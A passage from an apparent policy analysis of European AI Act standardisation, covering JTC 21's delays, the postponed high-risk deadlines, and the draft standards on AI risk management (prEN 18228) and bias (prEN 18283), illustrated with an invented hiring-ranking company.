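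The Commission's checks also take time. It told the committee in Copenhagen that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. Working group 5 had already shared its cybersecurity draft for this purpose, after agreeing it with the other groups. The Commission found enough wrong with it that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, with a new version due before Christmas and discussion of comments planned until the end of January 2026. Six months later, the standard was still a draft. The committee lost time on the rewrite, but it would have lost more if the Commission had refused to cite the finished standard.

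### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC oversee all of the two organisations' standards work. On 30 September 2025 they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had gone through public enquiry and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments. The committee had other projects competing for its experts' time. One was a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, a subject the Commission had not asked for, which JTC 21 has since published.

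At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, without the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

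According to ETUC's newsletter of November 2025, some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. The newsletter does not describe the concerns, but the measures give most of the committee less influence. The working group would normally write the text by consensus. Instead, the small group finishes it, and the working group receives it "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC replied that the arrangement was exceptional and temporary, and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone.

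If the enquiry vote is positive and CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish at once, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. For example, if Spain's standards body votes for the bias standard but asks for the top 5% in place of the top-ten count, the first edition could still appear with the top-ten count. If the Commission then cites that edition, companies can rely on it until the corrected one has gone through its own procedure, which may take years.

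EN 18286 shows what could go wrong with the fast route. The working group had been unanimous, so a positive enquiry vote must have seemed likely. If a few more countries had voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could have published the text without addressing the 1,288 comments first. Because the vote failed, the group had to revise the draft and hold a formal vote, yet it still took only a year to get from the group's agreement to citation. The fast route may be less useful than it seemed in October 2025, at least for drafts that national bodies have serious doubts about.

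The measures have not kept the programme on schedule. The calendar from the Copenhagen plenary set strict time limits on handling comments, and the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, originally due to enter enquiry on 12 February 2025, was then due on 23 January 2026. It entered on 28 May 2026, four months late, and by then covered only logging. The iTeh Standards catalogue now gives 30 May 2027 as the logging standard's publication date, well after the last quarter of 2026. Working group 1's guide to help companies prepare while they wait for the standards was also still a draft in July 2026.

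### New dates for the high-risk duties

The ranking company and other providers whose systems are high-risk because of their use originally had to comply by August 2026. Providers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other support.

Regulation 2026/1744, adopted by Parliament and the Council, sets fixed dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, including the ranking software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. This postpones the duties by sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second. Missing standards were an important reason for the delay. Another was that member states were late in setting up the authorities that are to enforce the Act.

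The Commission's proposal to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards would have given anyone who wanted a later start a reason to slow the committee down. Fixed dates remove that reason, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took exactly a year from the working group's agreement to citation. At that pace, any standard that leaves its working group after early December 2026 will miss the date for the ranking company, and one that just meets it will leave the company no time to apply the standard before the duties start.

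Small companies have the most trouble planning around the delay. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the planned standards. The researchers paid particular attention to start-ups and small firms, for which the standards matter a great deal, and they call the standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

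A large provider can send people to the working groups and see the texts develop. JTC 21's projects are confidential during development, so a ten-person company outside the committee normally first sees a draft at the public enquiry. If the company builds its logging and bias tests now, it may have to redo them when the standards arrive, but waiting could leave it a few months, or none, to read nine interlocking documents, change its software and test it again. The draft of EN 18286 gives small providers some relief by letting them adapt their quality systems to their size, as long as they keep the rigour and protection that the law requires. But a small company's software can harm as many applicants as a large company's, and the number of bias tests it needs depends more on the software than on the company's size.

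## The draft standard on AI risk management

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the ranking company to reduce the risks of its software until what remains is acceptable. Under the draft standard prEN 18228, the company would look for ways the software could harm people, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, reduce the risks, and compare the remaining risks with limits it had set in advance, which the draft calls risk acceptability criteria. Every provider must have these criteria but chooses its own level, so two companies can follow the standard equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same software.

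### Article 9 step by step

The European Commission's text of Article 9 divides risk management into four steps, which the provider repeats throughout the system's life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from using the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
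3. Evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected after sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from step 1.

Misuse appears in step 2 but not in step 1, and step 4 refers only to step 1. Read literally, the steps would let a provider estimate the risks of misuse without addressing them. A later paragraph mostly prevents this by requiring design measures against the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps. The draft standard is clearer because it includes misuse in risk identification.

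Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. If a manager deletes all applications from women before uploading the rest, the company that provides the ranking system can't prevent it and doesn't have to address that risk. If recruiters treat every score below 50 as a rejection, the company does have to address the risk, because it could stop displaying scores.

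It is less clear how far the provider must reduce risks. The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce them "as far as possible". In *Reasonableness and other principles for deciding how much risk management is enough*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and contrasted it with amendments from Parliament that introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. The final Act dropped "as far as possible". Providers must now reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and the residual risk must be acceptable.

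Neither phrase mentions cost. Suppose the ranking company could narrow a difference between two groups by one more percentage point if it spent two years' profits on new training data. This would be technically feasible, and Article 9 doesn't clearly allow the company to decline because of the cost. The company could argue that "acceptable" implies some sense of proportion, and that the Act aims to support innovation. The standard would be an obvious place to settle the question.

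Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. Checking the software for bias may require data on applicants' health or ethnicity, for example, and holding such data creates a privacy risk. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the software to fill apprenticeships. Companies that already manage risks under another EU law, such as makers of medical devices, can combine the two processes.

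### The public part of the draft

The official free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), contains the introduction and scope of the May 2026 draft. A longer sample, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, adds most of the definitions. Only the headings are public for the annexes and for Clauses 4 to 12, which contain the requirements. The table's right-hand column is an inference from the headings, because the draft's own table of correspondence, in Annex ZA, is not public.

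| Clause | Subject | Public text | Related part of Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Scope, references, definitions | Nearly all | None directly |
| 4 | Management duties, acceptability criteria, plan, file | Headings | Documented system; acceptable residual risk |
| 5 | Process and life cycle | Headings | Continuous process |
| 6 | Purpose, misuse, hazards, risk estimation | Headings | Steps 1 and 2 |
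| 7 | Risk evaluation | Headings | Step 2 |
| 8 | Testing | Headings | Testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| 9 | Risk control, residual risk | Headings | Step 4 and the order of measures |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | Headings | Acceptable overall residual risk |
| 11 | Review | Headings | Regular review |
| 12 | Activities before and after sale | Headings | Step 3 |

The headings show what a provider must address and in what order, and the definitions give a fair amount of detail about how. Neither shows how strict the duties are, for instance whether a provider must consult the people its system affects or is only advised to.

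The draft incorporates requirements from one other document, CEN-CENELEC's logging draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which it still lists under the old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". The two drafts depend on each other, and both are still changing.

### Setting the limits

The company sets limits on acceptable risk before it analyses any risks. Judging by the headings of clause 4, top management first adopts a policy for setting acceptability criteria. The company then uses that policy to set criteria for individual residual risks and separate criteria for the overall residual risk. It also writes a risk management plan and keeps a risk management file, which the draft defines as the records and other documents that the process produces.

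Suppose the ranking company is worried about applicants with career gaps. People have gaps because they raised children, were ill, cared for a relative or lost a job, and past employers may have held this against them. A suitable applicant is wrongly rejected if a recruiter never opens their CV because the software ranked it too low. The company's criterion could be that the rate of wrongful rejection for suitable applicants with gaps is at most 2 percentage points above the rate for other suitable applicants.

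This criterion is objective in that anyone with the test results can check it, but the company still has to justify choosing 2 points over 1 or 5. The draft's Annex D deals with "objective evidence" for acceptability criteria, and the draft defines this evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Data can show how large the gap is at rival companies or among human recruiters, but not how large a gap is acceptable.

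The draft defines acceptable risk as a level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The company is therefore supposed to find out what society accepts and apply that standard instead of its own. It can do this partly by consulting affected people or "proxies", such as campaign groups and independent experts. The draft describes consultation as useful when a provider defines its criteria. The consultation annex in the quality management draft, ELOT's *prEN 18286*, includes a section on estimating the impact on affected people. But if a trade union tells the company that no gap is acceptable and an employers' association thinks 5 points would be fine, the company still has to choose.

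### From hazard to harm

Clause 6 starts with the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and it can result from the system's interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants should expect some employers to use the scores to choose staff for redundancy, even though it sells the software only for recruitment. Applicants' use of chatbots to write CVs may also matter, because the software could start to reward a writing style over experience.

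The company then traces how its software could lead to harm. The draft separates four things, which Annex A sets out side by side in a table of examples. For career gaps, the chain might look like this:

- **Hazard**, a potential source of harm: the software learned from past hiring records to give lower scores to CVs with gaps.
- **Risk scenario**, apparently the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to people's exposure: an employer uploads 300 CVs, including one from a well-qualified nurse who spent two years at home with a baby, and the software scores her low.
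- **Hazardous situation**, in which people are exposed to the hazard: she is 80th on the list, and the recruiter usually stops reading at 30.
- **Harm**: the recruiter never sees her CV, and she may have suffered discrimination.

Separating the links helps because there is a different control for each one. The company could retrain the software, show recruiters a few strong CVs from further down the list, or advise employers to read beyond the top 30. These options would be harder to find if the company had written down only "risk of discrimination".

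The draft also covers groups that are more exposed to risk. Its definition of a vulnerable group includes people with protected characteristics, such as age or disability, and people in difficult social or economic circumstances. These circumstances can be temporary, and the draft gives job loss as an example. Many job applicants with career gaps would qualify, including some whom discrimination law does not specifically protect.

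### Estimating and evaluating the risk

The draft uses the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Makers of medical devices often split the probability in two, a method described in their own risk standard, ISO 14971:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm.

The following figures are invented. The ranking company assembles CVs from past vacancies and asks experienced recruiters, who can't see the software's scores, to pick out the suitable applicants. Of the applicants they pick, 400 have career gaps. The software ranks 100 of these too low for a recruiter to reach in the normal way, so P₁ is 25%. In a trial, recruiters find 20 of the 100 anyway and miss the other 80, so P₂ is 80%. The probability of wrongful rejection is 25% × 80%, or 20%, equivalent to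 80 of the 400 applicants. For suitable applicants without career gaps, it is 10%.

Under the draft, the probability of harm also depends on whether people can avoid or limit it. A worker may be able to step away from a machine that starts to shake, but a job applicant who doesn't know about the ranking can't avoid or limit the harm. The company therefore can't use this factor to lower its estimate.

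Severity is harder to estimate. The draft defines it as a measure, not necessarily numerical, of the possible consequences of a hazard. The company could use three grades: an applicant loses a few places but still gets a proper reading, misses an interview, or misses interviews at every employer that uses the software. But another provider could reasonably define the grades differently, which would make the two companies' results hard to compare.

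In risk evaluation (clause 7), the company compares its estimate with its criterion. The gap between the two groups is 10 points, which exceeds the limit whether it is 2 points or half a point, so the company must reduce the risk.

### Testing and risk control

Clause 8, on testing, has no equivalent among the main clauses of ISO 14971. JTC 21 presumably added it because Article 9 has detailed rules on testing. The provider writes a test plan covering the objectives, method and schedule, and later a report on the results. It can also test the system in real conditions, which may require participants' informed consent. This could be awkward for hiring software, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse an employer's request to take part in a trial.

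Clause 9 sets out a hierarchy of risk control. If it follows the Act's order, design comes first and a warning in the manual comes last, because a warning works only if a recruiter reads and follows it.

The ranking company replaces the employment dates in CVs with the total years of relevant experience before scoring, then repeats the test on the same applicants. The software now ranks 55 of the 400 too low. Recruiters find 11 of those and wrongly reject the other 44. The wrongful rejection rate falls from 20% to 11%, while the rate for other suitable applicants stays at 10%.

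The remaining gap is 1 point. A provider that allows 2 points passes and can go on to the next risk, while one that allows half a point fails with the same software and results. The second provider has to keep working on the software or keep it off the market. It could also loosen its limit, since clause 4.4.2 covers updating criteria as well as setting them. It would then have to run a new test, because Article 9 requires thresholds set in advance.

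The draft's method works the same way in both companies, and both have an objective criterion. The difference comes entirely from the number each chose.

The test is also too small to check either limit. With 400 applicants, an observed rate of 11% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the test can't reliably show that the gap is under 2 points, let alone under half a point. Measuring the rate to within half a point would take roughly 15,000 suitable applicants with career gaps. A careful criterion would therefore state both the largest gap allowed and how certain the company must be that the gap is within that limit. It would also limit the overall rate of wrongful rejection, because software that led recruiters to wrongly reject 20% of both groups would have no gap.

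### What remains, and what happens after sale

After applying each control, the provider checks that it works and evaluates the residual risk again. If the heading "Completeness of risk control" means the same as it does for medical devices, the provider must also check that it has dealt with all the risks it identified.

Clause 10 requires a separate judgement on the overall residual risk. The ranking company might find a 1-point gap for applicants with career breaks and a 1.5-point gap for applicants over 55, both within its limits. A 58-year-old who left work to care for her mother may face both, and her disadvantage could be larger than either gap. The draft gives the criteria for overall residual risk their own subclause, 4.4.3, evidently because the individual limits would not be enough.

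The process continues after sale. Under clause 12 the provider collects information from use, reviews it and acts on it. The ranking company does not get the most important information by default, because employers learn how well their hires perform but nothing about the applicants whose CVs they never opened. The company could ask a few employers to read a random sample of low-ranked CVs without seeing the scores. If the sample contains many strong applicants, the original estimate was too low.

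Some findings may also be serious incidents. The Act's definition, which the draft repeats with small changes, includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring could qualify even if the software worked as designed.

### The medical-device model and ISO 31000

JTC 21 based the draft on product safety, and its closest model is ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The scope of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for risk acceptability without specifying acceptable levels, in almost the same words as the draft. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file directly from the European edition of ISO 14971. The main steps also follow nearly the same order, from risk analysis, evaluation and control to overall residual risk, review and monitoring after sale.

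ISO 31000 is a general guide to risk management for organisations. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes its definition of risk management as activities to "direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gives similar guidance for organisations that work with AI. The draft's scope excludes risks to organisations, and Annex E deals with ISO 31000 separately.

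| | prEN 18228 | ISO 14971 | ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to whom | People the AI system affects | Mainly patients and users | The organisation |
| What counts | Damage to health; interference with fundamental rights | Damage to health, property or the environment | Any effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The provider | The manufacturer | The organisation |
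| Benefits weighed against residual risk | No clause with that heading | A separate clause | As part of the organisation's decisions |

Under ISO 31000, the ranking company could deal with the risk of discrimination claims by buying insurance against them. This would reduce the company's risk but leave the nurse in 80th place no better off, so insurance would not count as a control under the draft.

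The draft's biggest change from ISO 14971 is that it omits the clause on benefits. Under that clause, if a residual risk exceeds a device maker's limit and no further control is practicable, the maker can gather evidence that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. A heart pump with a fairly high risk of complications may still be acceptable because patients would die without it. JTC 21 may have left the clause out because the AI Act provides little basis for one. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis.

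Leaving out the benefits makes sense for hiring. The benefits of ranking software mostly go to employers, who save time, while the harm falls on applicants, so a company that could weigh the two against each other could justify a good deal of discrimination. But the omission also makes the limit more important. A device maker with a strict limit can still justify a product that misses it by pointing to the product's benefits. The ranking company cannot, so it has a reason to choose a loose limit from the start.

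Medical devices also have safeguards around ISO 14971 that the ranking company's software lacks. Other standards set numerical limits for particular hazards, such as electric current leaking from a device, and an outside body reviews all but the lowest-risk devices before sale, whereas the ranking company assesses its own software. Device makers also have a companion guide to ISO 14971, with sections on acceptability criteria and on evaluating overall residual risk, according to a preview from ANSI, the American standards institute. JTC 21 is preparing a checklist for AI risks, according to Portail Qualité, but a checklist is more useful for finding risks than for deciding how much risk to accept.

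### Should the standard set a level?

The main argument for letting providers set the level is that one standard has to cover very different uses, including hiring software, credit scoring, exam marking and systems that help run a water supply. A gap of 2 points between groups might be tolerable in one of these, lethal in another and meaningless in a third, so a single limit loose enough for all of them would protect hardly anyone.

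Some critics of standardisation also have reasons to prefer a standard without a limit. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The digital rights network EDRi made a similar case in *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, asking lawmakers to confine the standards to technical and procedural matters. A limit of 2 points would go well beyond those matters.

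But someone has to choose the number before the software goes on sale. If JTC 21 doesn't, the provider will, though it has no more legitimacy than the committee and has a direct financial interest in the answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that the Act's deliberately open-ended rules already make the provider responsible for judging the level of risk. The draft adds a procedure for that judgement but leaves the responsibility with the provider. The nurse's protection will then depend on which supplier her prospective employer chose, and a company that sets itself a strict limit will spend more and sell later than one that doesn't.

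The argument that uses differ is also weaker when a standard covers only one use. A general standard can't set one limit for everything, but a separate standard for hiring software could set a default limit and require reasons for any departure from it. None of the main standards JTC 21 is writing for the Act does this. The legitimacy objection would still apply, so lawmakers or a public authority should probably set such a default.

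The draft only partly meets the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable requirements. ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request* calls for the standards bodies to assess their own drafts before offering them for citation, and the Commission's criteria rule out arbitrary choices. An inspector can verify that the ranking company set a criterion before the test, recorded evidence for it and applied it, but she can't use the standard to verify that 2 points is acceptable. To object to a company that allows 8 points, she would need grounds from Article 9, discrimination law or the quality of the company's evidence. In *AI Trustworthiness*, the consumer organisation ANEC wants AI standards to give legal certainty through "clear and measurable requirements", which the draft fails to do on its most important point.

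This may not stop the Commission from citing prEN 18228. The Commission has cited the European edition of ISO 14971 for medical devices, even though its scope contains a nearly identical sentence. It also received the draft for review before the public enquiry, and the sentence remained in the version that went to enquiry. This suggests that the Commission did not consider the sentence disqualifying, though it has not yet made its final assessment.

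In February 2026 ETUC's newsletter described a standard with "clear and actionable guidance" and methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. By May the English scope no longer included either, although the Slovenian summary on the iTeh Standards page still does. JTC 21 may have concluded that it couldn't deliver such methods for fundamental rights. Anita Prinzie had raised the same difficulty in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a forum for standards experts. She wrote that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking, and asked for suggestions. The only reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involving affected people, but gave no method for setting a limit.

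### Fundamental rights as a kind of risk

The draft brings fundamental rights into product safety by changing the definition of harm. Harm includes damage to health, as in other safety standards, but also "interference" with a fundamental right, which means impairing the protection the right provides. Interference can occur without any loss and without the person knowing about it. This suits hiring well, because the definition covers the nurse in 80th place, who will probably never find out what happened.

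The definitions also separate rights by strength. No one may ever limit an absolute right, but the law allows interference with a qualified right under certain conditions. A further category, privately enforceable rights, covers rights that companies as well as states have a special legal responsibility to protect, for example under discrimination or data protection law. Annex C develops these distinctions. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, shows sections on who must respect a right, on a right's scope, strength and character, and on how to assess the extent of an interference (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The annex is informative, which in a standard means guidance, so a provider can comply without following it.

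Lawyers test an interference with a right differently from how engineers assess a risk. Under the EU's Charter, as set out on the EU fundamental rights agency's page *Article 52*, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and either serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. The test doesn't consider how probable the interference is, so a practice that fails it is unlawful even if it affects only one applicant in a thousand.

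The draft's definition of harm also covers some interferences that the law permits. The ranking company processes every applicant's personal data, which can interfere with their privacy even when data protection law allows it. If all such interferences are harms, every hiring system has a 100% probability of harm. The company then has to apply the legal test to separate permitted interferences from forbidden ones before it can use probability and severity sensibly.

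With discrimination, it also isn't obvious which applicants to count as harmed. Before the company changed its software, recruiters wrongly rejected 80 of the 400 suitable applicants with career gaps. At the rate for other applicants, they would have rejected 40 anyway, so the extra harm fell on about 40 people, although no one can tell which 40. The probability of harm is 10% if only the extra rejections count, 20% if every wrongful rejection counts, and 25% if the low ranking is itself the interference, whether or not a recruiter later finds the CV. All three figures come from the same test, and a provider could defend any of them.

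The choice of what to count as the harm also affects which controls seem to work. A recruiter who reads further down the list can prevent a missed interview, but the biased ranking already exists by then, and only a change to the software can prevent it.

Probability and severity are still useful for non-discrimination. The company has to choose between designs before anyone applies for a job, and a strict yes-or-no test would fail both versions of its software without showing which was better, even though the second spares 36 suitable applicants out of 400. JTC 21 also had little choice but to use probability and severity, because the Act itself defines risk in those terms.

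A reasonable way to combine the two approaches is to apply the legal test first. If the software deducts points for maternity leave, the company should remove that rule however rarely it changes a result. The company can then consider probability and severity when dealing with errors that no one intended and that it can reduce but not eliminate. The headings of Annex C are compatible with this order, but the annex is only guidance, so companies don't have to follow it. Better evidence would help companies judge probability and severity, and one of the main recommendations of FRA (2025), a study of high-risk AI, is to build an evidence base for assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

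### Comments during the 2026 enquiry

The public enquiry, which opened in May 2026, was the first chance for people outside the committee to comment on the draft, but their comments do not appear to be public. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), required people to register before they could read the draft or comment on it. In Germany, DIN took comments on the German and English edition until 11 November. ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026) includes a submission on the change to the draft's scope, but gives only its title. Public documents therefore do not show whether any national body asked for a limit on acceptable risk, or for Annex C to become a requirement. iTeh Standards lists the publication date as 30 March 2027, about eight months before the ranking company has to comply with Article 9.

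## What the AI Act and the draft bias standard require

The ranking company found its problem with career gaps by comparing two groups of applicants. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias, but it doesn't define bias or limit how much may remain. JTC 21's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, is supposed to explain how to look for it and what to do about the results.

### The Act's provisions on bias

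Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they identify. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out the text that the drafters have to work from. Davenport convenes working group 3, which is writing the bias standard.

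The second duty depends on how well a provider carries out the first. If the ranking company compares only women with men, it will identify no bias against older applicants and so will have none to mitigate. But such a narrow search would probably breach the first duty, because EU law also prohibits age discrimination in employment.

Under Article 10(3), data sets must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the provider intends the system to be used on. A provider can meet this requirement with a combination of data sets, so if a software firm's data has too few CVs from people over 55, the company could add CVs from a hospital. Article 10(4) also requires the data to suit the place and setting in which the system is meant to be used.

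Representative data can still be biased. If past employers turned down good applicants with career gaps, a complete and accurate record of their decisions will contain the same bias. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for the public bodies that combat discrimination, gives a similar example, in which CV-screening software learns to associate career breaks with poor performance and so disadvantages people who took parental leave.

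Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after sale. The ranking software, for example, might learn from recruiters' choices. Recruiters rarely read past the 30th CV, so they never pick the nurse in 80th place, and the software counts this as evidence that people like her are unsuitable and ranks them even lower next time. The Act calls this a feedback loop and requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of one "as far as possible", the phrase that lawmakers dropped from Article 9. If the company instead retrains the software itself once a year, Article 15(4) probably doesn't apply, but Article 10(2)(f) still requires particular attention to outputs that influence later inputs.

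Providers must also report results for separate groups. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to give the system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used, and to describe the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. The instructions for deployers must cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A provider that reports 94% accuracy for men and 81% for women could satisfy these duties, because they set no limit on the difference.

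Mittelstadt lists bias, accuracy and robustness among the terms the Act leaves undefined. He also points out that the Act gives no guidance on complying with discrimination law, even though Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that would violate it.

### Three meanings of bias

Statisticians, standards writers and lawyers are often talking about different things when they discuss bias.

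A statistical bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as that of a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) defines it as a consistent offset from "the true underlying value". For ranking software, the true value depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Suppose half of past applicants with career gaps were suitable, but employers invited only 30% of the group to an interview. If the software gives these applicants an average score of 30%, the score has no statistical bias as a prediction of invitations but is 20 percentage points too low as an estimate of suitability. The company could therefore remove the statistical bias by describing the score as a prediction of invitations, but the nurse would still rank 80th.

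Standards writers start from a much broader definition of bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI, defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. All ranking software is biased in this sense. For example, it should put experienced welders first when an employer needs a welder. The standards therefore use "unwanted bias" for the biases that need attention. Mittelstadt similarly distinguishes a neutral sense of "bias" from a normative one, and argues that the AI Act uses the normative sense.

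Discrimination is a legal concept, and in employment EU law prohibits it on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. For example, a rule that marks applicants down for career gaps may disadvantage women, who take more parental leave, even though it doesn't mention sex. The employer would then have to justify the rule, and a lack of intent to harm women would not be a defence.

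The table applies the three meanings to four versions of the ranking software.

| What the software does | Statistical bias | Unwanted bias | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every applicant five points too high | Yes | No, because it treats everyone alike | No |
| Misreads CVs with two columns and ranks them too low | Yes | Yes | Only if the layout is linked to a protected characteristic |
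| Correctly predicts that employers will pass over applicants with career gaps | No, as a predictor of invitations | Yes, if the company wanted to rank by suitability | Possibly indirect, unless justified |
| Marks down applicants over 55 because an employer asked for this | Not necessarily | No, for the company and the employer | Very likely direct |

The software that marks down older applicants on request is the clearest case of discrimination in the table, but a standard limited to unwanted bias might not cover it.

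### The draft bias standard

The German edition of prEN 18283 is dated November 2026. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) summarizes the scope in one paragraph and links to a page for ordering the draft, but doesn't include a table of contents. Only people who buy the draft or have access through a standards body can read the clauses. Public documents therefore don't show whether the standard requires any particular fairness metric, which groups a provider must compare, or whether any clause sets a limit.

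According to the summary, the draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data the provider uses to build or assess the system, as well as system or model bias, which can result from the design of the algorithm. If the hiring records undervalue people with career gaps, the ranking company's data is biased. If the company's engineers program the software to reward the longest unbroken period of employment, they introduce a similar bias that better records won't remove.

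The draft covers model bias, which goes beyond the wording of Article 10(2)(f) on data sets. This makes technical sense, because a biased ranking affects applicants whatever caused the bias. But Annex ZA will have to show which legal requirement the clauses on model bias cover. This could be Article 9, which requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights from any source, or, for feedback loops, Article 15.

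Davenport published an outline of the working version of 25 June 2025, which may have changed considerably since:

- Clauses 6 and 7 described how bias appears in AI systems and data sets, with examples.
- Clause 8 contained requirements for managing bias and connected them to risk management and quality management.
- Clause 9 covered assessment, including a process for data sets and a subclause on measures of bias.
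- Clause 10 covered methods for reducing bias in raw data and in annotations, which are the labels that people attach to data.
- Clause 11 covered methods for reducing the impact of bias.

The last two clauses seem to offer different kinds of treatment. The ranking company could reduce the bias itself by asking recruiters to judge old CVs again without seeing the employment dates, and replacing the biased labels with the new ones. If the company couldn't afford this, it could keep the old labels but prevent the software from using employment dates, which would reduce the effect of the bias on the ranking.

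Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the subclause on measures. Working group 3 was therefore still looking for expertise on a central part of the document two months after the original deadline for the standards. The group was not trying to standardise the Act's conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

### Who decides which bias is unwanted

The draft's published scope extends to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by their own specification for the system. For hiring software, these are the vendor and the employer. The phrase doesn't mention the people the system ranks, scores or rejects, who in this case are the applicants.

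In practice, whether a bias is unwanted will usually depend on what the provider wants. The ranking company has to design and test its software before it knows most of its customers, who will want different things, and it writes most of the specification itself. The nurse's low ranking is an unwanted bias if the company specifies software that finds the most suitable applicants, but it may be intended if the company specifies software that predicts whom the employer would invite.

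Referring to the specification makes sense because a general standard can't treat every preference for a group of applicants as a fault. For example, an employer running a scheme for people returning to work after caring for relatives might want software that puts applicants with career gaps first. Mittelstadt argues that harmonised standards can't define unwanted bias at a high level, because what is unwanted depends on the specific system.

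But the test in Article 10(2)(f) applies whether or not the provider wants the bias. A bias against applicants over 55 is likely to lead to prohibited discrimination whether the company overlooked it, tolerated it or put it in the specification. The scope's sentence on unwanted bias ends with "in the context of the AI Act", which could mean that a provider can't treat a bias as wanted if the Act requires the provider to address it. This is the most sensible reading, and JTC 21 could make it explicit by adding that no specification can exempt a bias covered by Article 10(2)(f).

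The committee may have changed the wording. ETUC's newsletter of February 2026 described the draft as addressing bias "not intended by the AI provider or AI deployer". This wording works better if the ranking company discovers a bias by accident and goes on selling the software, because the company clearly never intended the bias, even if one can argue about whether it still finds it unwanted. But the newsletter's wording is worse for deliberate bias, which it seems to exclude altogether, whereas the scope on DIN's page only "includes" unwanted bias and so leaves room for other kinds. Mittelstadt quoted the same wording as DIN's in 2024, so DIN's version may be the older one.

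Neither version would make deliberate discrimination legal, because the Act and discrimination law would still apply. The provider would also have no presumption of conformity for anything outside the standard's scope. The more realistic danger is that a provider never tests for a bias because the system's specification makes the bias look like correct behaviour. The company that predicts invitations could follow the standard in good faith, find that its predictions are accurate and never learn how many suitable applicants with career gaps it ranked too low.

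### The earlier documents on bias

JTC 21 can draw on TR 24027, which the international subcommittee SC 42 published in 2021, and on ISO/IEC TS 12791, which SC 42 prepared with JTC 21 and published in 2024.

TR 24027 is largely a catalogue of sources of bias and fairness metrics. It groups the sources into human thinking, data and engineering decisions. In hiring, a recruiter might trust the software's ranking too readily, the training data might omit people who applied on paper, and an engineer might choose a misleading feature. The contents list of the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), shows that the metrics include demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity. Each compares groups differently, and software can do well on one and badly on another.

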